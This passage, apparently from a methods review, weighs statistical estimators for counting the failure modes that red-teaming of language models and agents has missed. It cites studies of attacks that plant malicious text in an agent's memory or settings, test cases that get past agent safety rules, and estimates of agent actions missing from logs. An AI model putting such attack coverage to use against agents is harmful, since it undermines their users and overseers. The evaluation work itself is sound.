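The estimate can also be too high if people and models tend to find different failures, because their lists will then have little in common. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a system that generates tests to diagnose model failures, clustered equal numbers of failures from its own tests and from existing benchmarks. Only a small share of the clusters contained failures from both. Capture-recapture would take so small an overlap as evidence of many unseen failure modes, but the overlap may be small because the two sources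 test for different things.

Yu and colleagues' network test allows a rough trial of the method. The two groups of people found 104 and 62 weaknesses, with 46 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 140, 20 more than they found between them. The coding agent, working alone, found eight weaknesses that neither group had found, so at least eight of the estimated 20 are real. The true total may well be above 140, because both groups probably found many of the same easy weaknesses.

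Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows how badly capture-recapture can do with two similar sources. The study used the method to estimate how many actions an AI agent took, including those missing from every log. With only two activity logs, which lost entries in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true number in just 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, the final state of the system, raised that to 269 runs. In simulated tests, the estimates could also fail without any sign in the output.

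Two attacker models may resemble the two activity logs, because different language models often give similar answers. A tester would probably learn more by comparing an attacker model with human testers, or with failures real users have reported, than by adding a second attacker model.

Matching the lists is also difficult. In one of Theodoro's simulated tests, the interval contained the true number about 95% of the time when each action had an exact identifier, but only 40% of the time when the program matched actions by their effects. Failure modes have no identifiers, so testers have to decide which ones match. If they overlooked five of the 20 matches in the first example, the estimated total would rise from 120 to 160.

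Researchers can also use a second source to check an existing benchmark without estimating a total. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) derives safety rules from benchmarks for AI agents, generates new test cases and measures how many get past the rules. In an email environment with GPT-4o-mini, 32% of cases from a simple generator got past the rules, compared with 40% from a rival method and 56% from the paper's own method. The apparent gap in the benchmark therefore depended heavily on the generator used.

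### Filling in a fixed list

Many teams count how much of a fixed list they have covered instead of estimating an unknown total. For example, the first 500 successful attacks from *AutoRedClaw* covered all nine of its risk categories and all 12 of its attack strategies.

Coverage was lower when the researchers combined the two lists into 108 pairs of risk and strategy. In tests where malicious text was already in the agent's memory or settings, the successes covered more than 95 pairs, or about 88%. In tests where the attack first had to get the text there, they covered just over 65, or about 60%. The attacks also vary by stage and by which of five kinds of file they target, which makes 1,080 combinations, so the 500 successes could have covered at most 46% of them.

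Some of this coverage is by design, because the program regularly summarises which combinations have few successes and tells the generator to focus on them. A list that fills up quickly is therefore not evidence that few failures remain. This guidance also rules out a simple Good-Turing estimate from the same data, because it makes rare combinations more likely.

A fixed list can reveal specific gaps that the statistical estimates, such as Good-Turing, cannot. If the library's testers list Welsh as a language to test, an empty entry will show that their attacker has never succeeded in Welsh. The testers would still have to find out whether the chatbot resists Welsh attacks or the attacker just writes bad Welsh.

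### Has anyone tried this on red-teaming data?

No published study appears to have used Good-Turing, Chao1 or capture-recapture to estimate the failure modes a red-teaming prompt set has missed. The closest use that Theodoro cites is VSAT, a 2026 method that applies capture-recapture to security audits of web applications. A language model audits an application from several angles, and VSAT uses the overlap between the findings to estimate how complete the audit is.

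The nearest application in machine learning more broadly is Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*. They ask how much of the world a model will face falls into situations that are rare or absent in its data. If P(x) is the probability of situation x and N(x) is the number of times it appears in the data, the blind-spot mass for a threshold τ is

B(τ) = Σ P(x), summed over situations with N(x) < τ

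With τ = 1, this is the missing mass. A higher threshold also includes situations that have appeared too few times to judge how well the model handles them. Testers could use a higher threshold for the same reason, since one or two examples of a failure mode are rarely enough to show whether a fix has worked. In the worked example, the Good-Turing estimate for τ = 2 is (f₁ + 2f₂)/n, or 12%. This is the estimated chance that the next success comes from a mode the tester has seen at most once.

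Pal and colleagues report a blind-spot mass of about 95% at τ = 5 for both wearable motion sensor data and 275 hospital admissions. They take the agreement as evidence that the method is general. However, the result depends heavily on how finely they divide the situations. In one set of sensor data, adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to the type of activity increased the number of situations from 14 to 78 and raised the blind-spot mass. With only 275 admissions, a diagnosis must account for nearly 2% of them to appear five times, so a detailed list of diagnoses will almost inevitably produce a high blind-spot mass.

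The calculation also differs from the Good-Turing method that the paper describes. Pal and colleagues computed their results by setting P(x) to the share of the data in situation x, which gives unseen situations a probability of zero. At τ = 1, the result would therefore be 0% for any dataset. The difference matters less at τ = 5, but the 95% is the share of the data in situations that appeared one to four times.

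Red-teaming researchers could start with a simpler method, a discovery curve, which plots how many failure modes they have found after 50, 100, 200 and 400 successful prompts. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of recurring failure modes grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures sampled, but notes that nobody has measured the curve within a single application. If growth is logarithmic, each doubling of the sample adds about the same number of new modes, and there is no final total for Chao1 to estimate.

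Researchers could also test the estimators on a target whose failure modes they already know. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes this for software, using artificial programs for which the correct estimate is known. For red teaming, developers could train a chatbot to have, say, 50 deliberate weaknesses, let people and attacker models test it without telling them the weaknesses, and compare each estimate of the total with the true number.
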